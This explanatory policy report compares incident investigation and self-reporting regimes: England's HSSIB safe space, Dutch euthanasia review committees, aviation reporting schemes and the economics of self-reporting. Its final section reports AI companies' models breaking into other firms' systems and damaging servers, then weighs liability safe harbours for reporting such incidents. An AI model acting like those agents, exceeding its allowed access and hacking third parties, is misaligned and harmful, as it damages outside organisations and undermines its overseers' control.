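No exception in the schedule lets HSSIB tell the police about an ordinary crime simply because it was a crime. Suppose a nurse tells an investigator that a surgeon was drunk during an operation in which a patient died. The chief investigator can warn the hospital if the surgeon is still operating. But if the surgeon has retired, there may be no continuing risk, and HSSIB has no power to make a referral. The police could apply to the High Court for the interview, but they might not know it exists.

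HSSIB's reports are also inadmissible in civil and criminal cases, employment tribunals and professional disciplinary proceedings unless the High Court allows them in. This bar is much wider than the American one. Inquests, which do not decide liability, are not on the list, so a coroner can probably still use a published report.

### Objections from patients, the ombudsman and coroners

The health service ombudsman (PHSO), who investigates complaints that the NHS has failed to resolve, supported the creation of HSSIB but objected to the secrecy rules. PHSO's *Health and Care Bill* (2022) argued that Parliament gave the ombudsman extensive powers in 1967 and 1993 to obtain information, and that the bill would remove them without proper thought. The ombudsman's investigations were already private, with legal limits on disclosure, so the office saw no need for the bill to deny it access to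 HSSIB's protected evidence.

The ombudsman's case for access is harder to answer than a general demand for openness, because the ombudsman could have read an interview without publishing it. But the ombudsman decides whether the NHS has failed a patient, so a nurse who feared blame might be nearly as reluctant to let the ombudsman read her interview as to let her employer read it.

Patients have a more basic complaint, which is that the ban on disclosure applies to them too. A solicitor writing in Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)* described a client who had asked for documents under data protection law shortly before the 2022 Act passed. The solicitor thought she had an arguable case for seeing them until the Act cast "a cloak of secrecy" over the investigator's work. Peter Walsh had objected to much the same restriction in the 2018 draft.

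The Act does require HSSIB to publish its findings of fact and its analysis, and to have a process for involving patients and families as far as is practicable. This gives families an explanation, but they can't check it against the interviews. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, defended the arrangement before MPs in June 2026. She said there was "no doubt" that it improved safety and pointed to the long record of the air and rail investigators, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*. That record shows that protecting evidence is compatible with very good safety, but not how much of the improvement the protection caused.

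The bill originally gave senior coroners access to the protected evidence. A peer who wanted to remove this exception argued that no doctor could feel confident about speaking to HSSIB, because coroners would have to disclose relevant evidence in public, according to Parallel Parliament's *Health and Care Bill*. The government agreed to remove it in March 2022. The MP Philippa Whitford, who had served on the committee that examined the earlier draft, welcomed the change in *Health and Care Bill, Lords Amendments, 30th March 2022* (2022) because "it is critical that the safe space is safe".

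### The plan to move the investigator into the regulator

Penny Dash's July 2025 review recommended moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission (CQC). According to Parallel Parliament (2025), she wanted it to continue as a centre of excellence in a discrete branch of the CQC, and ministers accepted all nine of her recommendations.

The CQC inspects health care providers and can prosecute them for failing to provide safe care. The bill that would have given it HSSIB's functions would also have extended the time limit for those prosecutions from three years to five.

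The government's best argument was that a regulator has more influence over hospitals. Dash had found that investigations produced many recommendations but little tangible improvement. The Department of Health and Social Care expected hospitals to pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator, and thought inspectors and investigators could learn from each other. Karin Smyth, the health minister, told a Commons committee in July 2026 that HSSIB had been isolated and that patients faced more than 70 channels for giving feedback.

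Caroline Johnson, the Conservative health spokesperson, replied that HSSIB was hardly the cause of the clutter, because it had made only 56 recommendations while 30 public inquiries had made about 1,400, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026). She answers the complaint about numbers, but her figures don't show whether hospitals acted on the 56. Under the 2022 Act, anyone who receives a recommendation must reply in writing with the action they propose to take, but they don't have to follow the recommendation.

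The bill would have formally kept the safe space after the merger by barring the CQC's regulatory staff from seeing protected material unless one of the exceptions applied. But according to Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, an MP pointed out in one debate that the CQC has a legal duty to act on information it receives, which could make staff who gave evidence doubt that their words would stay confidential.

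Even the CQC, which stood to gain the new powers, saw a problem. According to Patient Safety Learning, the CQC's regulatory arm might apply to the High Court to use an investigation report while its investigation arm argued against the application. Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* reported that the CQC told MPs it had yet to determine whether any practical arrangement could completely resolve the conflict.

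Investigators might also have found it hard to criticise their new employer. Benneyworth told MPs that a directorate inside the CQC would find it very difficult to comment on the CQC's work or make effective recommendations to it.

Johnson also warned about political control. In its impact assessment, the government expected the health secretary to direct "the vast majority" of investigation topics, under a power that ministers had seldom used. But the 2022 Act already gives ministers that power, so they could use it more often without a merger.

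A review body can sit inside a larger organisation and still have its evidence protected. The AAIB is part of the Department for Transport, and the High Court protected most of its evidence from the police. But a different organisation, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates airlines. An ICAO training presentation says that accident investigators should be independent of, or separate from, the civil aviation authority. The CQC plan would have removed that separation between investigator and regulator in health care.

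HSSIB responded cautiously in public in May 2026, asking for its work to remain separate from regulation to preserve the trust of patients, families and staff (HSSIB, 2026). Ministers promised not to carry out the transfer until the CQC, which had well-known problems, had improved. The plan passed the Commons before the government dropped it. The bill was still in the House of Lords in mid-November, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026). HSSIB does not need the bill to pass, because its powers and its duty of secrecy come from the 2022 Act.

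## Dutch medical review committees and the public prosecutor

In the Netherlands, the committees that review euthanasia must notify prosecutors whenever they find that a doctor broke the statutory rules, whereas England's health investigator has no power to report an ordinary crime to the police. The Dutch committees also filter cases, because prosecutors normally don't assess a case if the committee finds that the doctor followed the rules. Another Dutch committee, which reviews late terminations of pregnancy and the ending of newborns' lives, only advises prosecutors, sending them its opinion on every case and leaving the decision to them. All of these committees are review bodies because none of them can punish anyone.

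### Why euthanasia is still a crime

Article 293 of the Dutch Criminal Code makes it an offence to end a person's life at their request, and article 294 does the same for assisting a suicide. A doctor escapes punishment only by reporting the death and meeting six "due care criteria". These come from the euthanasia Act of 2002, which the review committees publish in English as Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding*. The doctor must:

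- be satisfied that the patient's request is voluntary and well considered
- be satisfied that the suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement
- have told the patient about their situation and prognosis
- have concluded, together with the patient, that there is no reasonable alternative
- have consulted at least one independent doctor, who must see the patient and give a written opinion on the first four criteria
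- have carried out the act with due medical care

Keeping the offence gives doctors a reason to report. Under the prosecutors' policy, the College van procureurs-generaal's *Aanwijzing vervolgingsbeslissing inzake actieve levensbeëindiging op verzoek (Euthanasie en hulp bij zelfdoding)* (2017), a doctor who does not report a death loses the exemption and can rely only on general criminal defences, in special cases. The Dutch politicians Jetten and Koekkoek have put out for consultation a draft bill, described in their *Memorie van toelichting*, that would delete the offence for doctors and leave the rest of the euthanasia Act unchanged.

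A lawyer, a doctor and an ethicist review each report, and the lawyer chairs the panel. They need all three kinds of knowledge to apply the criteria. For example, whether any treatment was left to try is mostly a medical question, and whether an old written declaration counts as a request is partly a legal one.

The panel treats three of the criteria as questions of fact, checking whether the doctor informed the patient, consulted a colleague and carried out the act properly. The other three concern what the doctor believed, so the panel examines how the doctor investigated and reasoned, and asks whether a doctor could reasonably have reached that belief. It can therefore clear a doctor even if its own members would not have reached the same conclusion.

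There are five regional committees, which had 54 members in total at the end of 2025. The health and justice ministers appoint members for four years, renewable once, and can dismiss them for unsuitability, incompetence or other compelling reasons. Ministers may not influence the committees' findings.

### One report, step by step

In the most common kind of case, a family doctor ends the life of a cancer patient at home. The doctor must notify the municipal pathologist, the local official who examines the body. The doctor also hands over a file containing a report on the case, the independent doctor's opinion, parts of the medical record and the patient's written request, if there is one.

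A prosecutor still has to clear the body for burial or cremation, as with other unnatural deaths. If the pathologist suspects that the patient never asked to die, the case goes straight to the prosecutor as a possible homicide. Otherwise the pathologist sends the file to the regional committee.

A lawyer on the committee's staff then sorts the file. In 2025 the staff provisionally marked 95% of reports as raising no questions, according to the committees' annual report (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, *Jaarverslag 2025*). A full panel reads these files online and can discuss them there. If all three members agree that the criteria were met, the doctor gets a short letter saying so, and neither the prosecutors nor the Health and Youth Care Inspectorate is told about the case.

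The panel meets in person to discuss the remaining cases. Some types of case always go to a meeting, including those involving a psychiatric disorder, advanced dementia or a patient under 18. Panel members can also refer a case to a meeting if they have doubts while reading it online, which they did 65 times in 2025. They asked doctors for a written explanation in 18 cases and invited them to an interview in 23.

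A panel cannot find against a doctor without first offering an interview. The doctor may bring someone to the interview and comment on the written record. The panel must also post its draft finding and the file in a secure forum where the members of all five committees can respond. This makes it harder for one region to be stricter or more lenient than the others.

By law the committee has six weeks to reach a finding and can extend this once by another six. In 2025 it took 37 days on average, despite a backlog caused by a staff shortage in 2024. To clear the backlog, the committees cancelled all meetings for two months and temporarily stopped publishing findings.

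### What follows an adverse finding

The committee sends an adverse finding to the Board of Procurators General, which heads the Public Prosecution Service, and to the Inspectorate. It must also give prosecutors any information they request to assess the doctor's conduct. The Dutch committees therefore have no equivalent of the English "safe space". A doctor's statements in a committee interview can end up in a criminal file, and the doctor knows this when deciding how much to say.

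The Board can open a criminal investigation, drop the case (with or without conditions) or charge the doctor. Under its directive, the committee's finding carries great weight but is not binding. The Board's decision depends mostly on which criterion the doctor failed. The directive calls two of them "substantial": the voluntary, well-considered request and the unbearable suffering without prospect of improvement. Failing either should lead to prosecution, barring exceptions. For failures on the other criteria, the Board can take a milder step, such as a meeting in which a prosecutor points out the doctor's mistakes.

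The Inspectorate decides separately what to do about the doctor. It can bring a complaint before a medical disciplinary tribunal, which can impose penalties ranging from a warning to removal from the professional register. The Inspectorate then tells the prosecutors how it has dealt with the case. If the doctor's only failing was in carrying out the procedure and there is no danger of a repeat, the Board may decide that the Inspectorate's action is enough.

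These powers are rarely used. The health minister told parliament in *Aanbieding RTE jaarverslag 2025* (Hermans, 2026) that the committees received 10,341 notifications in 2025, about 6% of all deaths in the country, and made seven adverse findings. The figures for 2024 come from *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport, 2025), and those for 2014 from a document of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate.

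| Year | Notifications | Adverse findings | Adverse findings per 10,000 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5,306 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 2022 | 8,720 | 13 | 14.9 |
| 2023 | 9,068 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 2024 | 9,958 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 2025 | 10,341 | 7 | 6.8 |

The rates are approximate because a committee may decide in January on a report it received in December. Still, notifications have nearly doubled since 2014, while the rate of adverse findings has been about one in 1,500 cases in most of these years.

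Five of the seven adverse findings in 2025 concerned how the doctor carried out the procedure. One doctor had sat in on the patient's conversation with the independent doctor, and another had not obtained an independent psychiatrist's opinion for a patient with a psychiatric disorder. So for most of the cases that reach the Board, its directive allows a milder response than prosecution. In the Act's first 16 years, prosecutors charged none of the doctors whom the committees had referred.

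### The dementia case of 2016 to 2020

The first doctor prosecutors charged worked in a nursing home in The Hague. Her patient was a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Years earlier the woman had signed a declaration asking for euthanasia if she ever had to go into a nursing home for people with dementia. She later revised it, and the new wording suggested she wanted to choose the moment herself. By 2016 she was living in a nursing home and could no longer make that choice. She sometimes said she wanted to die and at other times said it was too soon.

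The Act lets a doctor rely on a written declaration when a patient can no longer express a wish. The doctor judged this declaration sufficient, and the independent doctors she consulted agreed. In April 2016 she put a sedative in the patient's coffee without telling her. The patient nevertheless moved during the injections, and relatives held her while the doctor finished.

The regional committee found against the doctor. It thought the declaration too ambiguous to count as a request for euthanasia in those circumstances, and held that the doctor should have stopped when the patient moved. The committee sent its finding to both enforcers, which pursued their cases at the same time.

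A regional disciplinary tribunal reprimanded the doctor in July 2018 in response to the Inspectorate's complaint, and on appeal the central tribunal reduced this to a warning in March 2019. The prosecutors wanted a court to settle how far a doctor may rely on an unclear declaration. They asked the District Court in The Hague to find her guilty but impose no punishment. In September 2019 the court cleared her, holding that the act was not punishable because she had ended the patient's life on request and had met the due care criteria.

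The prosecutors did not appeal, but the procurator general at the Supreme Court brought both cases there "in the interest of the law", a procedure for settling a legal question without reopening a defendant's acquittal. The Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that a doctor may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia. It said doctors should interpret the request in light of all the circumstances to find out what the patient intended, and need not stick to the literal words. It let the criminal judgment stand but quashed the central tribunal's decision, because the tribunal had demanded a request that left no room for interpretation.

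The case took four years from the patient's death, a long time for a doctor to be under suspicion. It also shows that a committee's adverse finding can be challenged. On much the same facts, the committee and two disciplinary tribunals faulted the doctor, a criminal court cleared her, and the Supreme Court agreed with the criminal court on the main point of law. The committees revised their published guidance later in 2020 to match the Supreme Court's ruling.

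### A committee that only advises

No Act of parliament exempts doctors from criminal liability if they terminate a pregnancy after 24 weeks because of a severe fetal disorder, or end the life of a suffering newborn. They can rely only on the general defence of necessity, which applies when somebody breaks the law because of an overriding duty. A ministerial regulation sets out criteria of care, but these only indicate whether that defence is likely to succeed. Prosecutors therefore have to consider each case, including those where the committee thinks the doctor acted properly.

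The Dutch committee that reviews late terminations of pregnancy and the ending of life in newborns and children aged one to twelve (Beoordelingscommissie late zwangerschapsafbreking en levensbeëindiging bij pasgeborenen en kinderen van 1 tot 12 jaar) has a criminal lawyer as chair, an ethicist and four doctors from relevant specialties. A doctor must report to it within three months. The committee sends its opinion to the Board of Procurators General as "weighty advice", and also sends adverse opinions to the Inspectorate. Between 2016 and 2025 it received 38 reports: 36 on late terminations, one on a newborn and one on a child aged between one and twelve. The Board has never opened an investigation or prosecuted a doctor after receiving the committee's opinion, according to the committee's *Jaarverslag*.

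The procedure for children aged one to twelve, which the ministers added in February 2024, gives prosecutors a larger role. The regulation has no criteria for this group yet, because there have been too few cases to develop them. The pathologist's report goes to the Board, which asks the committee for an opinion and can add its own questions. The first such report arrived at the end of 2025, and the committee planned to consider it in 2026.

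In other ways the 2024 changes brought the advisory committee closer to a filter. It used to send the Board the patient's medical data along with its opinion, but now it normally sends only the opinion. According to the *wijziging van de Regeling beoordelingscommissie late zwangerschapsafbreking en levensbeëindiging bij pasgeborenen* (Staatscourant, 2024), the Board believed that it could decide on the opinion alone and wanted to underline how much weight it gave the committee. For the same reason, the ministers insisted on a criminal lawyer as chair, over the objections of the doctors' federation KNMG, which preferred two chairs.

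The Board can still investigate a doctor whom the committee has cleared, for instance if it learns something the committee did not know. But a prosecutor who has only the committee's account of a case will seldom have grounds to disagree with it, which makes the formal power to decide every case much weaker in practice.

Until 2024 this committee also acted as a filter for late terminations in which the fetus could not be expected to survive outside the womb. According to the prosecutors' directive in Staatscourant (2017), a favourable opinion closed such a case. An adverse opinion went only to the Inspectorate, which could alert prosecutors if it suspected a crime. The gynaecologists' professional association now reviews these cases.

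### Which design brings in more reports?

The Netherlands has tried both designs for euthanasia itself. In the 1990s doctors reported through the pathologist to the prosecutor, who decided every case. Regional committees began work in late 1998, but at first they only advised. The 2002 Act turned them into a filter. The prosecutors' directive in Staatscourant (2003) noted that, unlike under the old law, only adverse findings would go to the Board.

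National surveys and the official evaluations of the Act have tracked the share of cases that doctors report. Researchers take a sample of death certificates, ask the doctors in confidence what they did, and compare the estimated number of cases with the number of official notifications.

| Year | Who decided on prosecution | Estimated share of cases reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Prosecutors, in every case | 18% |
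| 1995 | Prosecutors, in every case | 41% |
| 2001 | Prosecutors, in every case, with a committee's advice | 54% |
| 2005 | Prosecutors, only after an adverse finding | 80% |
| 2010 | Prosecutors, only after an adverse finding | 77% |
| 2015 | Prosecutors, only after an adverse finding | 81% |

The jump in reporting between 2001 and 2005 fits the idea that doctors report more readily when a panel that includes a colleague stands between them and the prosecutor. But reporting had already more than doubled in the early 1990s, before there were any committees. The 2002 Act also added the exemption to the Criminal Code, so a careful doctor had less to fear whoever read the report. The drugs that doctors used were changing too, and this affected the reporting rate because researchers counted some cases as euthanasia that the doctors did not. Most of the unreported cases involved opioids or sedatives,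 and the doctors often didn't think of what they had done as euthanasia. When doctors used the recommended drugs, they nearly always reported. The committees probably helped, but their effect can't be separated from that of the other changes in these figures.

There is no similar estimate for late terminations and newborns. Ploem, Krol and colleagues evaluated the regulation in *Evaluatie Regeling beoordelingscommissie late zwangerschapsafbreking en levensbeëindiging bij pasgeborenen*, and Staatscourant cites their finding that doctors were already reporting before they had any formal duty to. That counts against the view that doctors will not report if prosecutors see everything. But one reported newborn case in ten years is very few, which could mean that doctors hardly ever end a newborn's life or that those who do don't report it.

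Several organisations that commented on the 2024 changes feared that doctors would remain uncertain and reluctant, particularly without criteria for older children. The ministers replied that they expected the changes to at least reduce the problem. They also planned information for parents and doctors, training for doctors, and a support centre where doctors could get advice from colleagues. The KNMG also pointed to a gap unrelated to doctors' fear of prosecution. The committee can see medical data only with the parents' consent, so it can't take up a case if they refuse.

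### Are the euthanasia committees too lenient?

The committees made adverse findings in seven of more than 10,000 cases. Their defenders can argue that the number is low because most of the screening takes place while the patient is alive, not because the committees approve cases automatically. An independent doctor has to see the patient and write an opinion beforehand, and doctors turn down many requests. Mariëtte Moussault, who coordinates the committees, writes in the annual report that refusals may well outnumber the cases that go ahead. Few of the cases that pass this screening would be expected to fail review.

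But the low rate of adverse findings is partly due to how the committees judge. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that a committee may find in a doctor's favour even when it has noticed shortcomings, depending on how serious they are. There are therefore fewer adverse findings than cases in which something went wrong. Committees also decide most cases from the file alone, so they can miss whatever the two doctors left out. The low rate is consistent with either careful doctors or lenient committees. Having outsiders reread a random sample of the files decided in the doctor's favour would be a better test than counting referrals.

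A related criticism is that the system relies on doctors to report themselves. A doctor with something to hide has little reason to report, and the committees can't review deaths they don't know about. In their own directive, prosecutors acknowledge that this makes the pathologist's examination important. But a doctor can conceal euthanasia by certifying a natural death, in which case nobody calls the pathologist. The survey estimates are somewhat reassuring, because they come from confidential answers and suggest that most non-reporting is due to how deaths are classified. They are weaker evidence about deliberate concealment, since a doctor who has hidden a crime may not admit it to a researcher either.

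The most serious objection is that the Act lets three people appointed by ministers decide criminal liability, since they can end a homicide case behind closed doors by majority vote. The committees also write much of the detail of the rules they apply. For example, they noticed that when a procedure went wrong, some doctors gave more muscle relaxant without starting again, so the patient might regain consciousness while paralysed. After consulting the KNMG's guideline committee, the review committees adopted a new rule. Since 1 July 2025, they have found against any doctor who lets 30 minutes or more pass between the coma-inducing drug and the last dose of muscle relaxant, unless the doctor has started again with a new drip in the meantime.

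The committees saw a pattern across many reports, traced it to a gap in doctors' knowledge and got the professional guideline changed by the end of the year, which is the kind of safety improvement an accident investigator hopes to achieve. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, and the Dutch committees seem to do a fair amount of both. But parliament never voted on the new rule, and doctors who breach it also have their names sent to the prosecutors.

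The government replies that parliament deliberately limited the prosecutors' role so that doctors who follow the rules would know where they stand. It adds that parliament left the decision to prosecute with prosecutors and the verdict with the courts. This works well enough for adverse findings, as the dementia case showed, because a committee that is too strict refers the doctor and a court can eventually correct its reading of the law. It doesn't work when a committee is too lenient, because the case is then closed and normally no prosecutor or judge learns of it.

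The committees partly make up for this by publishing all their findings on patients with dementia who could no longer decide for themselves, and on young patients with psychiatric disorders, so outsiders can check the reasoning in some of the most disputed cases. In 2025 they published a few dozen findings in all. For nearly all the other deaths, the only record of why the doctor was cleared is a short letter and a confidential file.

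## Whether protection from penalties makes people report

Dutch doctors reported more of their euthanasia cases once the law exempted careful doctors from punishment, but so much else changed in those years that the increase doesn't show how much the exemption mattered. Aviation regulators have offered pilots and air traffic controllers similar protection in return for reporting, and economists have worked out when a rational offender would accept such an offer.

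### The decision to report

Suppose a company has broken a safety rule and nobody outside knows. If it stays silent, an enforcer will find out with probability p and impose a penalty F, so silence costs pF on average. If it reports, it pays a reduced penalty R for certain. A company that weighs only penalties reports when

R < pF

With a one-in-five chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, pF is 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million. The company reports only if the reduced penalty is below that, so halving the fine to $5 million would not be enough.

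The threshold drops as detection becomes less likely. A near miss that left no trace outside the company might have a 1% chance of discovery, in which case R must be below $100,000. A safe harbour for near misses therefore has to remove almost the whole penalty.

Companies also lose customers and pay lawyers when an incident becomes known, and a regulator can't waive those costs. Call them E, and assume for simplicity that they are the same whether the company reports or gets caught. The company now reports when

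R + E < p(F + E)

If E is $3 million, silence costs an average of $2.6 million (0.2 × $13 million), while reporting costs at least $3 million. The company therefore stays silent even if the regulator offers full immunity. To make reporting the less expensive choice, the regulator would have to raise the chance of detection above 23% or the penalty for silence above $12 million.

### Kaplow and Shavell's result

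Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proved that lower penalties for people who confess need not weaken deterrence. In their basic model, people commit a harmful act if they gain more from it than the penalty they expect. An authority examines a random share p of the population and imposes a fine F on each offender it finds. If the authority lets offenders report themselves and pay exactly pF, their expected penalty stays the same, so the same people commit the act. But the authority saves money because it no longer has to examine anyone who has confessed.

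For example, suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies break a rule, and the authority examines a fifth of all companies at $50,000 each. Those 200 examinations cost $10 million. If the 100 offenders report themselves, the authority examines a fifth of the other 900 and spends $9 million. It can't stop examining companies, because then nobody would have a reason to report themselves.

Penalties still deter violations only if R, the penalty for a company that reports itself, stays close to pF, the expected penalty for one that doesn't. Suppose a company could save $1.5 million by breaking the rule. An expected penalty of $2 million would deter it, but if R is only $1 million, the company can break the rule, report itself and still gain $500,000. The theorem therefore supports a discount for reporting but not full immunity.

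The basic model assumes that offenders know they have broken the rule, know their chance of being caught, and care only about average cost. It also assumes that examinations are accurate and that fines cost nothing to collect. Kaplow and Shavell relax some of these assumptions. People who dislike risk benefit from replacing an uncertain penalty with a fixed payment, and self-reporting saves even more when examinations are sometimes wrong. But the cost of processing reports can cancel the savings. Self-reporting may also save nothing where officers simply watch for violations, since a road needs about as many police however many drivers confess.

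Kaplow and Shavell also consider why many offenders don't report. The discount may be too small, or people may underestimate the penalty or not realise that they broke a rule. Others know that they are unlikely to be caught, which could be a serious problem with AI. A company whose agent damaged another firm's servers may expect the victim to notice, but if the agent misbehaved on an internal network, the company may expect that nobody will. Offering the same discount in both cases would mostly bring in reports of incidents that would have been discovered anyway. For crimes that the police already know about, Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction when there is little evidence against the person who confesses and a small one when there is a lot.

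The model doesn't count the value of lessons for others, which is most of what a review body wants from a report. If one company's report lets ten others close the same hole in their test networks, that benefit may outweigh some loss of deterrence.

### NASA's reporting system

In December 1974 an airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, the investigation found that people in aviation were not sharing information. The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It arranged for NASA to receive the reports because it expected people to report more if their regulator never saw their names.

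Pilots, cabin crew, mechanics, air traffic controllers or anyone else can report a hazard or mistake to NASA. NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the reporter and sends it back as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy. The FAA does not ask for the reports and cannot use them for enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, and sends the FAA copies of both, all without removing the names.

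If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation against someone who filed a report. But it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the person's certificate if the case meets the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
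- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

This waiver does not cover air traffic controllers, who have a separate programme.

The pilot's choice is much easier than the company's in the formula. Filing with NASA doesn't alert the FAA, so it doesn't increase the risk of getting caught, and it removes the penalty if the FAA finds out anyway. Filing is therefore worthwhile whenever there is any real chance of detection. AOPA says pilots often file for this reason.

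Boldmethod, an aviation training company, says the system has received over 1.5 million reports since it opened in April 1976. This total shows that people use the system, but not how many would have reported without the waiver. Frontier AI developers could not rely on the same anonymity, because there are so few of them that outsiders could often guess which one had the incident.

### Denmark's law of 2001

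In 1997, freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007). Christensen mentions no change in penalties at the time, so fear of publicity alone may have deterred people from reporting. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) likewise describes confidential systems in which reports fell dramatically or stopped after court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had made them.

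A Danish law that came into force in August 2001 made flight safety reporting compulsory, banned the authorities from disclosing reports, and protected people from prosecution based on what they reported. To get immunity, a person must report within 72 hours. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse as exclusions. People can be fined for failing to report or for breaking confidentiality. Employers may still retrain air traffic controllers or take them off duty if safety requires it.

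The law also gives each person involved a reason to report before someone else does. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is safe from punishment only if the controller has reported it too. In the formula, the pilot's duty to report raises the controller's p.

The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) states that air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year after the change, up from 15 the year before. It also gives 15 as the earlier number of reported "losses of separation", in which aircraft come too close together, so it seems that controllers had previously reported almost nothing else. There were 40 to 50 reports of these losses after the change. On a like-for-like basis, then, reporting roughly tripled, a large increase but far smaller than the 65-fold rise in total reports.

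Reports of operational incidents in flight rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, which suggests that the increase lasted.

The increase in reporting in Denmark can't be attributed to immunity alone. Denmark introduced immunity at the same time as a duty to report, a fine for failing to report and strict confidentiality. Naviair, the air traffic control company, also briefed its controllers at length, let them report electronically and told them what its investigators had found. Any of these measures could have increased reporting, and no comparison group had the duty to report without the immunity.

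### Did flying become safer?

More reports can mean more accidents, more trivial entries or more honesty. Reports improve safety only if someone finds a pattern in them and fixes the cause. Naviair thought that its information gathering had become more focused and that it was spreading lessons better, but these process improvements don't show that accidents fell.

Christensen gives one series that comes closer to measuring safety, the number of runway incursions (cases of an aircraft being on a runway when it shouldn't be) in Danish private aviation:

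| Year | Runway incursions |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

The regulator had used the reports to trace the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, and it ran a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002. The later decline in reported incidents is encouraging, but they may have doubled in 2003 because pilots were more willing to report after the campaign, and some of the fall may have come from pilots losing interest in reporting. Even if the whole decline was real, the campaign was the direct cause, and the reporting law helped by giving the regulator the information it needed to target the campaign.

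Safety can also improve when reporting does not. FlightGlobal reported that an independent study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. Eurocontrol blamed the poor reporting on the lack of legal protection in most European countries. But the evidence of improvement included better compliance with safety requirements, which is also an indirect measure of safety.

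These results are even harder to apply to companies. A pilot's main worry is usually a fine or a suspended licence, and the FAA can waive both. A large company may also face lawsuits from victims and shareholders, which a regulator's promise not to penalise it would not prevent. Pilots also have a reason to be careful apart from penalties, because they are on board the aircraft. If an AI company's test goes wrong, the people harmed may be far away, so the company's caution depends more on the penalties that a safe harbour would remove.

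### The dispute over AI companies

In September 2026, after several AI companies had disclosed break-ins by their models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee not to exempt the companies from liability. He argued that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, he told the companies that the government could not absolve them of responsibility (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

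Bessent's point about incentives agrees with Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which full immunity weakens deterrence. But the requests he was answering were not for a reporting safe harbour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations while the industry worked on voluntary standards. OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI. A company could benefit from such a limit without reporting anything.

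Another objection is that the government could make reports compulsory instead of giving up leverage to get them. In October the White House's AI task force called reporting a national security duty. It did not specify a penalty for companies that failed to comply, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, and a duty without a penalty gives a company little more reason to report. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said the group was considering mandatory reporting and that companies were responsible if their products hacked websites (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)).

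By 12 November the task force was urging agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious incidents. An unnamed official said that the agencies' existing grounds for action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information, according to Bloomberg's account in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The account lists no exceptions for recklessness or concealment.

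It isn't clear how much criminal liability there is to waive. The main US hacking statute refers to "knowing" or "intentional" conduct, and the companies describe their models' break-ins as accidents. Former prosecutors quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* disagreed about whether a reckless test could lead to charges. If a conviction is unlikely even after detection, immunity from prosecution offers a company little benefit and probably won't lead to many reports.

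Supporters of a safe harbour can reply that it need not protect the worst conduct. The aviation schemes exclude deliberate violations or gross negligence, and New Zealand's aviation regulator excludes reckless conduct. For AI, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* describes a proposal that would legally protect companies that report and sanction negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI, a research organisation, has proposed trying out a safe harbour.

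Excluding recklessness makes the offer less certain, because a company can't be sure how an enforcer will judge its behaviour. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, the psychologist James Reason estimated that aviation organisations judge only around 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. If an AI company put its own risk of being judged reckless at 10% and the full penalty were $10 million, the expected penalty for reporting would be $1 million. This is below the $2 million threshold in the first example, so an offer with this exclusion can still make reporting worthwhile. Excluding concealment is easier to justify, since it removes protection only from companies that hide the facts.

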